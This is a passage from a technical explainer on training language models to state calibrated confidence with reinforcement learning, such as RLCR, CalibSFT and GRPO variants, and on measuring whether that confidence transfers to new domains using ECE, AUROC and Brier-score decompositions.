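The average RLCR reward is 0.175, and each response's advantage is its reward minus that average. If all four responses follow the format, they receive the same format reward, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. The update discourages the confident error almost four times as strongly as the hesitant one.

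The advantage applies to the whole response, so it is a noisy signal of how good the stated confidence was. The update reinforces the second response, including its confidence of 0.4, which was too low for a right answer. It discourages the third, although 0.3 was a fairly sensible confidence for a wrong answer. The model learns better confidence only because, over many groups, responses with better confidence are reinforced more or discouraged less.

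RLCR can also learn from questions that give plain RLVR no training signal. If all four answers to a question are wrong, three with 0.9 confidence and one with 0.3, every advantage under RLVR is zero. Under RLCR, the answer with 0.3 confidence gets an advantage of +0.54 and the others get −0.18 each. But if all four have 0.9 confidence, the advantages are zero again, so the model learns from such a question only if its confidence varies between answers.

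### Why RLCR drops the division by the standard deviation

Now suppose that three responses state 0.9 and one states 1.0, and that all four answers are right or all four are wrong.

| Advantage of the response that states 1.0 | All right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.0075 | −0.1425 |
| With the division | +1.73 | −1.73 |

Without the division, the possible loss from stating certainty is 19 times the possible gain, which preserves the Brier score's 95% threshold. The division makes the loss and gain equal, so training favors stating certainty once the chance of being correct exceeds 50%.

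Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 categories of events, each with its own random probability. When they trained with the log score, standard GRPO pushed the forecast to the lowest available value for every category with a probability below 50% and to the highest for every category above it. They also calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found the same bias.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, that share fell to 7.9%.

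Damani and colleagues adopted the change from this work because they thought it might help with extreme miscalibration. The change probably matters less for RLCR than for forecasting. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO divides all of their advantages by the same number, so their relative sizes stay the same. Wang and colleagues used a version of GRPO that includes the division, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR only on such mixed groups, and reduced its in-domain ECE from 0.34 to 0.14.

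Many reinforcement learning runs also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, usually with a KL penalty. RLCR has no such penalty, which lets the stated confidence move far from its initial values but also allows larger unwanted changes. Damani and colleagues suspect that a small penalty would have reduced a formatting fault in one of their mathematics models.

### Questions of varied difficulty

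If a model had the same chance of success on every question, it could earn the full calibration reward by always stating that chance as its confidence. Suppose instead that its chance of success is 20% on one third of the questions, 50% on another third and 80% on the rest. Always stating 0.5 then reduces the reward by an average of 0.06 per answer compared with stating the actual chance for each group, so training rewards the model for telling the questions apart.

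Damani and colleagues get such differences from 20,000 questions of the modified HotpotQA described in the previous section. A third of the questions come with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one, and a third with neither. The missing paragraphs give the model a visible reason to be less confident. On held-out questions of this kind, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 on questions that all had both paragraphs.

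The mathematics training set contained 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000. It included only problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved at most 70% of the time, which excluded easy problems but not those Llama never solved. Qwen2.5-7B got 48% of the held-out problems right before training, so its training included plenty of both successes and failures.

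Work on agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, follows the same principle. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on 45 tasks chosen for their mixed outcomes.

Some training systems discard every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong. Wang and colleagues used this filter for most of their runs, including RLCR. The filter does not harm RLVR, but with a calibration reward it removes the questions the model always gets wrong, which are where the model most needs to learn low confidence.

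### When the grader is wrong

A calibration reward teaches the model to predict whether the grader will accept its answer. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 90% confidence, even when its answer is certain to be correct.

Grading errors also disturb training more than under RLVR. In RLCR, a right answer with confidence *q* earns 2*q* more than a wrong one with the same confidence, so a grading error at 95% confidence changes the reward by 1.9, compared with 1 under RLVR. Damani and colleagues found that grading noise in mathematics datasets can make training unstable. They kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

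Damani and colleagues used a cruder grader for HotpotQA, which accepts only an exact match with the reference answer. For Jacques Sernas's nationality, the reference is "Lithuanian-born French", so the grader marks "French" wrong. A model trained with this grader learns how likely its answer is to be true and also how likely its wording is to match the reference. On several other datasets, they used a language model as the grader, which can accept different wording. Some of the calibration error on those datasets may come from this change.

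### Outcomes that are random in themselves

In forecasting, a single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, even when the grader makes no mistakes. If a team has a 70% chance of winning a game, neither a win nor a loss shows that 70% was the right forecast. The table gives the Brier reward for four forecasts of such a game.

| Forecast | Team wins | Team loses | Average over many games | Scored against 0.7 |
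|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.04 |

The honest forecast scores best on average, but in any single game another forecast scores higher. If the team wins, the update favours a forecast of 0.9, and if the team loses, it favours 0.5. Sampling more forecasts does not reduce this noise, because all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same result. Factual questions are different because the model can give several answers to one question and the grader marks each separately.

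In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) studied this problem with win probabilities during American football games. Training on the Brier score of each result made calibration worse, because a single result was too noisy a target and the updates made the model's reasoning incoherent.

They addressed each cause separately. They replaced the game's result with the share of past games that teams won from a similar situation, which corresponds to the last column of the table. They also avoided training on the reasoning, either by having the model forecast directly, without reasoning first, or by excluding the reasoning text from the update. A 7-billion-parameter model that forecast directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, but its Brier score only equalled that of a simple estimator using tabular data, so the language model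 added no accuracy. The method also requires many comparable past cases, which are available for football but not for one-off political events.

Single random outcomes still seem usable as rewards if there are many of them and the update rule adds no bias, but they can damage the written reasoning. Turtel and colleagues also rewarded single results, and their model's ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.054 with the modified GRPO and about 110,000 questions. They did see the damage to reasoning that Singh and colleagues describe. Without safeguards, the model mixed Chinese into its English and wrote fragments of nonsense, so they added penalties for both. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports better Brier scores for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on real-world results. RLCR reached an ECE of 0.02 on the random-draw puzzles from the previous section, where the model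 wrote no analysis of its uncertainty.

### Favourite confidence values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model generates, and a model that nearly always states about 95% confidence rarely generates one with a different value. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, stating 40% instead of 95% would raise the expected reward by 0.30. But if the model states 40% in one of every 1,000 responses, a group of 32 will include such a response only about 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected push towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it.

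During training with RLCR and two other calibration methods, ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The models had mostly lowered the confidence values they gave most often. After training, the RLCR model correctly answered 91% of MATH-500 problems and 52% of the harder MinervaMath problems, a gap of 39 points, but its average confidence on the two sets differed by only 10 points.

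Although the RLCR model favours certain confidence values, it still got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its average AUROC on eight mathematics test sets rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after. The decline during training may partly reflect the filter that kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, since right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart on those questions than on easy or hopeless ones.

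### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues propose a stage of supervised fine-tuning called CalibSFT, in which the model imitates prepared examples before reinforcement learning begins. They build the examples from the model's own responses:

1. The model answers each of 36,915 mathematics questions 50 times, which gives about 1.85 million responses.
2. Each response gets a target confidence, which is half the question's success rate plus half the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 20 times out of 50, its right responses get 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and its wrong ones get 0.2.
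3. The target replaces the confidence in the response, while the rest of the text stays the same.
4. Since 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the training set takes an equal number of responses for each value, 349 for each of 100 values.
5. The model learns the confidence from all of these responses but the reasoning and answer only from the correct ones, so that it does not learn to copy mistakes.

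In the example, the average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the success rate. The mixture therefore keeps each question's average target equal to its success rate, while giving correct responses a higher target than wrong ones. Balancing the set in step 4 breaks this guarantee because it changes how often each kind of response appears. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of balancing and found that calibration remained comparable.

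They then ran five reinforcement learning methods on Qwen3-8B with and without this stage. The methods were RLCR; *Rewarding Doubt*; Ma and colleagues' DCPO; CoCA, which puts the confidence before the answer; and C3RL, which uses a reference accuracy for each question and a confidence scale from 0 to 9. The in-domain tests were eight mathematics sets, and the out-of-domain tests eight sets of factual and general reasoning questions.

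| Method, without → with CalibSFT | In-domain ECE | Out-of-domain ECE | Out-of-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

All the averages improved, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell in only 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test set. The gains were most consistent where the models had been very overconfident.

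CalibSFT is not enough without reinforcement learning. By itself, it reduced out-of-domain ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but out-of-domain AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. The model became less confident on unfamiliar questions and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limited generalization of supervised training. Adding RLCR afterwards raised the AUROC to 0.713.

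The comparison also favours CalibSFT in one respect, because the models that received it had more training. CalibSFT requires 1.85 million responses, whereas the reinforcement learning stage trains on roughly 82,000. Part of the benefit could also come from questions the model always fails, which CalibSFT includes but the later stage filters out.

Other methods use rewards to widen the range of confidence values. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a model that states its confidence both before and after reasoning. The first training stage rewards only the format, the second rewards only the calibration of the confidence stated before reasoning, and the third adds a reward for correctness. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards for using varied confidence values and for ranking answers correctly across questions. In its mathematics experiments, the rewards for variety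 helped but were not enough without the one for ranking, since a model can vary its confidence at random.

### RLCR's 500-example warm-up

Damani and colleagues also tried a supervised stage before RLCR, but for a different purpose. On mathematics, their model's analyses of its own uncertainty remained generic. One problem was to count the different films watched by five friends, who saw some together and others separately. The model did not subtract some of the shared films and answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis covered possible ambiguity in the wording but not the calculation error.

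For the warm-up, the base model solved 500 problems, and the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote an analysis of each solution. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to check the solution step by step, in the first person and in at least 300 characters, without solving the problem again. The analysis did not have to include a confidence score. The base model was then trained on its own solutions with these analyses attached, which taught it how to examine a solution. It learned to state its confidence during the usual RLCR training that followed.

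On mathematics, the warm-up raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08. The model's analyses now referred to particular steps of its solutions. In other domains, the warm-up lowered accuracy.

### One domain or a mixture

Damani and colleagues expect more diverse training data to help confidence generalize, but no published experiment appears to compare training on one domain with training on a mixture under a calibration reward. Their HotpotQA and mathematics runs don't provide this comparison because neither mixes the two domains. The runs also differ in prompt, learning rate and maximum response length, as well as in subject.

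*CalibraRL* (2026) comes closer. It trains a separate model on each of three sets of factual questions and tests every model on all three sets, but it does not train a model on the combination. The nearest evidence on mixing is from linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a model's chance of success from its internal activity. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes trained on both trivia and school mathematics generally gave the most reliable estimates on related tasks. On MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions from many subjects, the mixture helped some models and not others, and probes trained on a single dataset were sometimes better.

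The result may not carry over from probes to reinforcement learning, because a probe leaves the language model unchanged, while reinforcement learning also changes its reasoning and answers. A direct test would train separate models on HotpotQA, Big-Math and an equal mixture of the two, with the same prompt and total number of questions, and then measure their confidence in a third domain.

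## Measuring whether confidence transfers to a new domain

A good calibration score on unfamiliar questions is weak evidence that confidence has transferred. A model can score well by always reporting high confidence if the questions are easy, or low confidence if they are hard.

Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) makes this point about a commercial classifier whose maker advertises calibrated probabilities. Two companies may define spam in the same way but receive different mail. The classifier gives both companies the same probability for the same message, so its probabilities can match the frequency of spam at one company but not at the other.

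### Designing the test

A transfer test should change the questions and keep the model, prompt and sampling settings fixed, because even small prompt changes can affect the results. When Damani and colleagues told one of their mathematics-trained models not to put arbitrary numbers in its answers, its average accuracy on five other datasets rose by six points and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21.

The new questions should differ from the training questions in subject, answer format and difficulty. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets: trivia with no paragraphs to read (TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts), multiple-choice questions on common sense (CommonsenseQA) and advanced science (GPQA), and mathematics problems (GSM8K, at school level, and the harder MATH-500). Answer format matters because a blind guess is right a quarter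 of the time on a question with four options, but almost never on an open-ended one. Difficulty varied widely across the datasets, with RLCR's accuracy ranging from 12% to 91%.

Comparing the calibration-trained model with the untrained one shows whether training improved confidence at all, and comparing it with the RLVR model shows what the calibration reward added. Comparing it with a separately trained classifier shows whether a model needs to learn confidence together with answering. Damani and colleagues trained two such classifiers from further copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one with log loss and the other with squared error. Each reads a question and the RLVR model's solution, then predicts whether the answer is right. Accuracy is therefore the same as for the RLVR model, and only the confidence differs.

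### What the average leaves out

The table gives the ECE of each method on each dataset, with RLCR's accuracy as a guide to difficulty.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | Untrained | RLVR | Log-loss classifier | Squared-error classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
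| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Average | 56% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

RLCR has the lowest average, but its lead over the log-loss classifier depends on SimpleQA. Without that dataset, the classifier averages 0.16 and RLCR 0.18. RLCR stands out because its worst result, 0.34, is much better than any other method's worst.

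RLVR scores far better than RLCR on calibration in CommonsenseQA, but Damani and colleagues warn that this is a coincidence. The RLVR model states 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset, and here it happens to get 91% of the questions right. Its AUROC is 0.50, so its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, whereas RLCR's AUROC is 0.73. RLCR's calibration error of 0.30 is still a failure. Only 9% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error, and the rest must come from confidence that was too low.

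SimpleQA makes the squared-error classifier look better than it is, in the opposite way. Its Brier score of 0.11 is the best on that dataset, but the RLVR model gets only 12.4% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 12% would also score 0.124 × 0.876 = 0.11. On GSM8K, the same classifier has an ECE of 0.63. Because 80% of the answers there are right, an error that large is possible only if its confidence is far too low. The classifier seems to assign low confidence to unfamiliar answers in general, which helps its score on SimpleQA because most of the answers there are wrong. The two classifiers had nearly the same ECE on HotpotQA (0.07 and 0.09), so their in-domain results did not show how differently they would behave on other datasets.

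Wang and colleagues found a similar case on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model they trained with DCPO had an ECE of only 0.02 because its confidence clustered around its accuracy of 83%, but its AUROC was 0.59. Adding CalibSFT raised the AUROC to 0.76 but also raised the ECE to 0.14, so ranking the two models by ECE would favour the one whose confidence is worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

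Combining datasets in one calibration chart can also hide errors. RLCR is overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, and these errors partly cancel when the results are averaged at each confidence level.

### A base-rate check

A simple check compares a model's Brier score with that of a forecaster that states the same confidence for every question. If the model gets a share *p* of a dataset right, always stating *p* gives a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), as Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Always stating a different constant *q* adds (*q* − *p*)² to that score.

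Damani and colleagues do not report this check, but their published accuracies are enough to calculate it. The table compares the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model with two such forecasters. One always states 56%, the model's average accuracy over the six datasets, and the other states the model's accuracy on the dataset being tested.

| Dataset | Brier score, always 56% | Brier score, each dataset's accuracy | Brier score, RLCR |
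|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| GPQA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| MATH-500 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

RLCR beats the single constant on every dataset except GPQA, so its confidence carries useful information in new domains. The other methods in the table of ECEs do worse on average than even a constant of 50%, which requires no knowledge of the datasets and has a Brier score of 0.25. Their average Brier scores range from 0.27 for the log-loss classifier to 0.46 for RLVR.

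But RLCR does worse than a baseline that always predicts the model's average accuracy on each dataset. The model has not learned how hard each domain is for it. If it is consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence is about 46% on the first and 61% on the second. That 15-point difference is much smaller than the 79-point difference in its accuracy.

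The forecaster with a constant for each dataset has an unfair advantage, because finding those constants requires graded answers from every dataset, which RLCR was trained without. The comparison shows how much the model would gain from being given its accuracy in each domain, not how well it should do without that information.

The same check is often expressed as a Brier skill score, which *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes as the Brier score normalized by that of a naive system. It is usually calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the naive system's. RLCR's skill score is about +0.14 against the single constant and −0.23 against the constants for each dataset.

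Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether models recognize hard domains, by correlating average confidence with accuracy across datasets. Their mathematics-trained RLCR model had a correlation of 0.77 on eight mathematics datasets and 0.51 on eight others. CalibSFT raised these to 0.96 and 0.73. With only eight datasets, a correlation below about 0.71 could easily be due to chance, so the 0.51 is weak evidence that the RLCR model recognizes hard domains. A model could also have a high correlation and still be overconfident on every dataset.

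### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines three quantities that can change separately when a model moves to a new domain. To separate them, group the answers by stated confidence. Let *w* be a group's share of all answers, *q* its stated confidence, *a* its accuracy and *A* the accuracy over all answers. Then

Brier score = Σ *w*(*q* − *a*)² − Σ *w*(*a* − *A*)² + *A*(1 − *A*).

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this result to Murphy (1973) and calls the calibration part reliability, the discrimination part resolution and the base-rate part uncertainty.

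*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. A group's average Brier score is (*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*), by the formula given earlier for a single answer. Averaging the first term over the groups gives the calibration part. Averaging *a*(1 − *a*) gives *A*(1 − *A*) minus the variance of the groups' accuracies, and that variance is the discrimination part.

The ten invented answers from the first section, six of them right, show how the parts behave.

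| Confidence stated | Calibration part (lower is better) | Discrimination part (higher is better) | Base-rate part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.231 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 0.361 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.361 |
| 1.0 on every answer | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

The calibration part of the Brier score measures whether "70% still means 70%" in a new domain, which ECE measures in a different way. The discrimination part measures whether the model can still tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as does AUROC. A lower Brier score alone doesn't show either. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) points out that a lower score may come from better discrimination instead of better calibration. It can also come from the base-rate part, which changes with accuracy.

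For example, on GSM8K the Brier score is 0.20 for RLVR and 0.14 for RLCR. But RLCR also answers 86.3% of questions correctly, compared with 80.1% for RLVR, which lowers the base-rate part of the score from 0.16 to 0.12. About two thirds of RLCR's apparent advantage therefore comes from its higher accuracy.

For the same reason, Brier scores from different datasets are not comparable. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts of osteoporosis that were all 10 points too high scored 0.064, while perfect forecasts of smoking scored 0.168. The osteoporosis forecasts scored better only because those outcomes were easier to predict.

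When results are pooled across datasets, a model gets credit for discrimination just for knowing how hard each domain is. In the base-rate check, replacing a single constant confidence with a separate constant for each dataset improves the Brier score by 0.074, which is exactly the variance of RLCR's six accuracies. Within a single dataset, that knowledge doesn't help discrimination, and the model has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can do one well and the other badly, so pooled results and results for each dataset measure different abilities.

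*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* calls a forecast useful if its discrimination term is larger than its calibration term, which means it scores better than always predicting the base rate. By that standard, RLCR is clearly useful only on TriviaQA. But Hoessly warns that even perfect forecasts score close to the base rate when the outcome is about equally likely in every case. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR does discriminate (AUROC 0.73), but its low confidence worsens its Brier score more than the discrimination improves it.

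*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied this split to reasoning models and to probes of their internal activity. The models' stated confidence had a large calibration error and little discrimination, while the probes had almost no calibration error and better discrimination. For stated confidence, the sum of the three parts differed from the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 because each group covered a range of values. This gap matters only when methods' scores are very close. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper scoring rule, including the log score.

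### Deciding which answers are right

Every one of these measures depends on the grader, so a change of grader between domains can look like a failure of transfer.

Damani and colleagues graded answers by exact match when training on HotpotQA, but used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the grader on four of the six new datasets. They gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but left out the model's reasoning, which might have biased the verdict. Switching to a more lenient grader could explain part of RLCR's low confidence on CommonsenseQA, but not its overconfidence on SimpleQA.

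Wang and colleagues graded answers by different rules for different datasets. For PopQA, a set of factual questions, an answer is correct if it contains an accepted name. For WebQuestions, it must exactly match the full set of reference answers. RLCR's ECE on WebQuestions was 0.56, and some of that apparent overconfidence may come from the strict rule. For TriviaQA, they used Qwen3-8B as the grader. They had trained their models from Qwen3-8B too, so the grader may make some of the same factual errors and mark their wrong answers as correct.

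The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that other language-model graders can be biased too. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that two common families of word-overlap measures disagreed substantially with each other and with language-model graders. A researcher could improve the ranking of a favoured confidence method by choosing the grader. The paper uses the average of several language-model graders as its reference because a single grader can give different verdicts on the same answer.

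*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) examines another possible source of error, response length. If a grader tends to accept longer answers and a confidence method also scores them higher, AUROC will be too high even if length is unrelated to correctness. Researchers can look for such problems by grading a sample from each domain by hand and checking whether the grader's mistakes are related to confidence.

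### Getting a number from every model

RLVR models never learn to state a confidence, so Damani and colleagues let the RLVR model finish its answer, then add a sentence that says time is up and leaves the model to fill in its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. They prompt the untrained model for a confidence and use the same sentence as a fallback.

Part of RLCR's calibration advantage over RLVR comes from its written analysis rather than its reward. Giving the RLVR model RLCR's analysis prompt lowered its average out-of-domain ECE from 0.46 to 0.39, and removing the analysis from RLCR raised its ECE from 0.21 to 0.26. Most of the gap between the methods remained after either change.

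How the number is read also matters. Fan and colleagues compared the number each model wrote with an average over the digits it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. This average can differ between two answers even when the model writes the same number for both. The table shows models trained on code and tested on mathematics.

| Model and reading | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, written number | 0.73 | 0.34 |
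| RLCR, written number | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| RLVR, weighted average | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| RLCR, weighted average | 0.83 | 0.17 |

When confidence is read as the weighted average, RLCR's advantage in AUROC disappears, but its advantage in ECE remains. The RLVR model already had information about which answers were right, but its written numbers did not reflect it. In the other direction, from mathematics to code, RLCR's lead in AUROC shrank from 0.07 to 0.02. Anyone claiming that calibration training improves discrimination in new domains should therefore report how confidence was read. The improvement is still real for users who see only the written number.

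The confidence scale can also change the result. Wang and colleagues trained RLCR models to state confidence in different formats. Out-of-domain ECE was 0.33 with percentages and 0.24 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", which they scored as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The words may look better calibrated partly because even "high" counts as only 75%, which limits overconfidence. AUROC was lower with the words (0.64) than with percentages (0.69).

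### Sampling error

GPQA has only 448 questions. RLCR's accuracy on it is 41.5%, with a 95% margin of 4.7 points, so its lead of two points over the untrained model could easily be chance. Its AUROC is 0.55 with a margin of 0.05, which is barely distinguishable from guessing, if at all. On SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, the margin on accuracy is only one point.

Brier scores also vary by chance. Hoessly simulated perfect forecasts of 300 events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The typical score was 0.167, and 95% of scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190. When two models answer the same questions, researchers can reduce this noise by resampling the questions and recalculating the difference between the models each time.

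Small datasets also inflate ECE, because a chance gap between confidence and accuracy counts as error in either direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model spreads its confidence evenly over ten groups of GPQA questions. Each group has about 45 questions, and chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.05. A model that gives every question the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has only one group, so its expected ECE is about 0.02. On small datasets, ECE therefore favors the model whose confidence is less informative. Damani and colleagues give margins of error for accuracy, AUROC and Brier score, but not for ECE.

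Those margins reflect only the choice of test questions, but results can also vary between training runs. Over three runs, Fan and colleagues' RLVR model had an in-domain ECE on code of 0.18 ± 0.07, compared with 0.075 ± 0.005 for RLCR. A single RLVR run could therefore make the benefit of a calibration reward look much larger or smaller than it is.

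## Transfer from training on factual questions

The RLCR model trained by Damani and colleagues has an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and an average ECE of 0.21 on six datasets it was not trained on. That average is seven times the HotpotQA error, but well below the untrained model's 0.40 and RLVR's 0.46. AUROC hardly changes, at 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets, compared with 0.50 for RLVR on both. RLCR's ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones therefore transferred much better than its calibration.

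### From reading passages to recalling facts

During training on HotpotQA, the model can learn to lower its confidence when the passages don't contain the answer. TriviaQA and SimpleQA have no passages, so the model has to estimate how likely the answer it recalls is to be correct.

| Dataset | Main demand | ECE, RLVR → RLCR | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | recalling obscure facts | 0.88 → 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
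| TriviaQA | recalling trivia | 0.38 → 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | advanced science | 0.60 → 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | harder mathematics | 0.61 → 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | 0.09 → 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

SimpleQA improved most, by 0.54, but still has the largest error. One of its questions asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud, but all three models named someone else. The untrained model gave 95% confidence and the RLVR model 100%. The RLCR model wrote in its analysis that the name it had given was not well known in the field, and gave 25% confidence. This is far better for a wrong answer, but still high given that the model answers only 12% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

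RLCR did not improve on RLVR's ECE on GSM8K, and did worse on CommonsenseQA, where RLVR's near-certainty happened to suit an easy dataset. RLVR was overconfident on GSM8K, but some of RLCR's error there must come from underconfidence. RLCR gets 86% of the questions right, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.14 of its ECE of 0.20. RLCR's confidence also separates right from wrong answers on GSM8K, which RLVR's does not.

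The low ECE that makes TriviaQA look like the clearest success is partly due to luck. RLCR gets 61% of TriviaQA questions right and 62% of HotpotQA questions, so a model that kept its usual level of confidence would have been close to calibrated. The AUROC of 0.73 is better evidence of transfer.

The same caution applies to the average ECE. RLCR answers 44% of held-out questions correctly when they have the same missing passages as its training questions. A model that gave every answer 44% confidence would have an average ECE of 0.24 on the six datasets, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of RLCR's improvement over RLVR in ECE could therefore come from no longer giving answers near-certain confidence. Outside HotpotQA, only about 30% of the answers RLVR gave with 80% to 90% confidence were right. Giving every answer the same lower confidence could not raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68, so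 that rise is stronger evidence that something useful transferred.

### Separately trained classifiers

Besides the two classifiers from the previous section, Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe on the RLVR model's final-layer activity and computed the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. For another baseline, they continued training the RLVR model with the Brier score, but only on the analysis and confidence that follow the answer.

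| Source of confidence | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Six other datasets, ECE | Six other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of answer words | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Squared-error classifier | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Brier training after the answer only | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
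| Log-loss classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the classifiers nearly match RLCR. On the other datasets, the log-loss classifier's ECE is close to RLCR's, but its AUROC is ten points lower. The gap is widest on GSM8K and TriviaQA, where the classifier has an AUROC of 0.57 on both, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for RLCR. Each classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, so this approach also takes more compute to run.

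The probe takes little compute but is much less reliable. Its ECE is 0.15 on MATH-500, the lowest of any method, but 0.81 on CommonsenseQA, where it gave very low confidence to answers that were mostly correct.

In mathematics, word probabilities are good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on GSM8K, both higher than RLCR's. On SimpleQA they score 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Damani and colleagues argue that word probabilities are poorly calibrated because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it down, so the words are nearly certain whether or not the answer is right.

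Brier training after the answer uses the same scoring rule as RLCR but transfers only about as well as the log-loss classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest that it may fall short of RLCR because the RLVR model's less varied outputs make it a poor starting point, or because training answers and confidence together may help the model learn both. The experiment changes both factors at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

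### The reward and the written analysis

Damani and colleagues tested both RLCR and RLVR with and without the written analysis. The table shows averages over the six new datasets.

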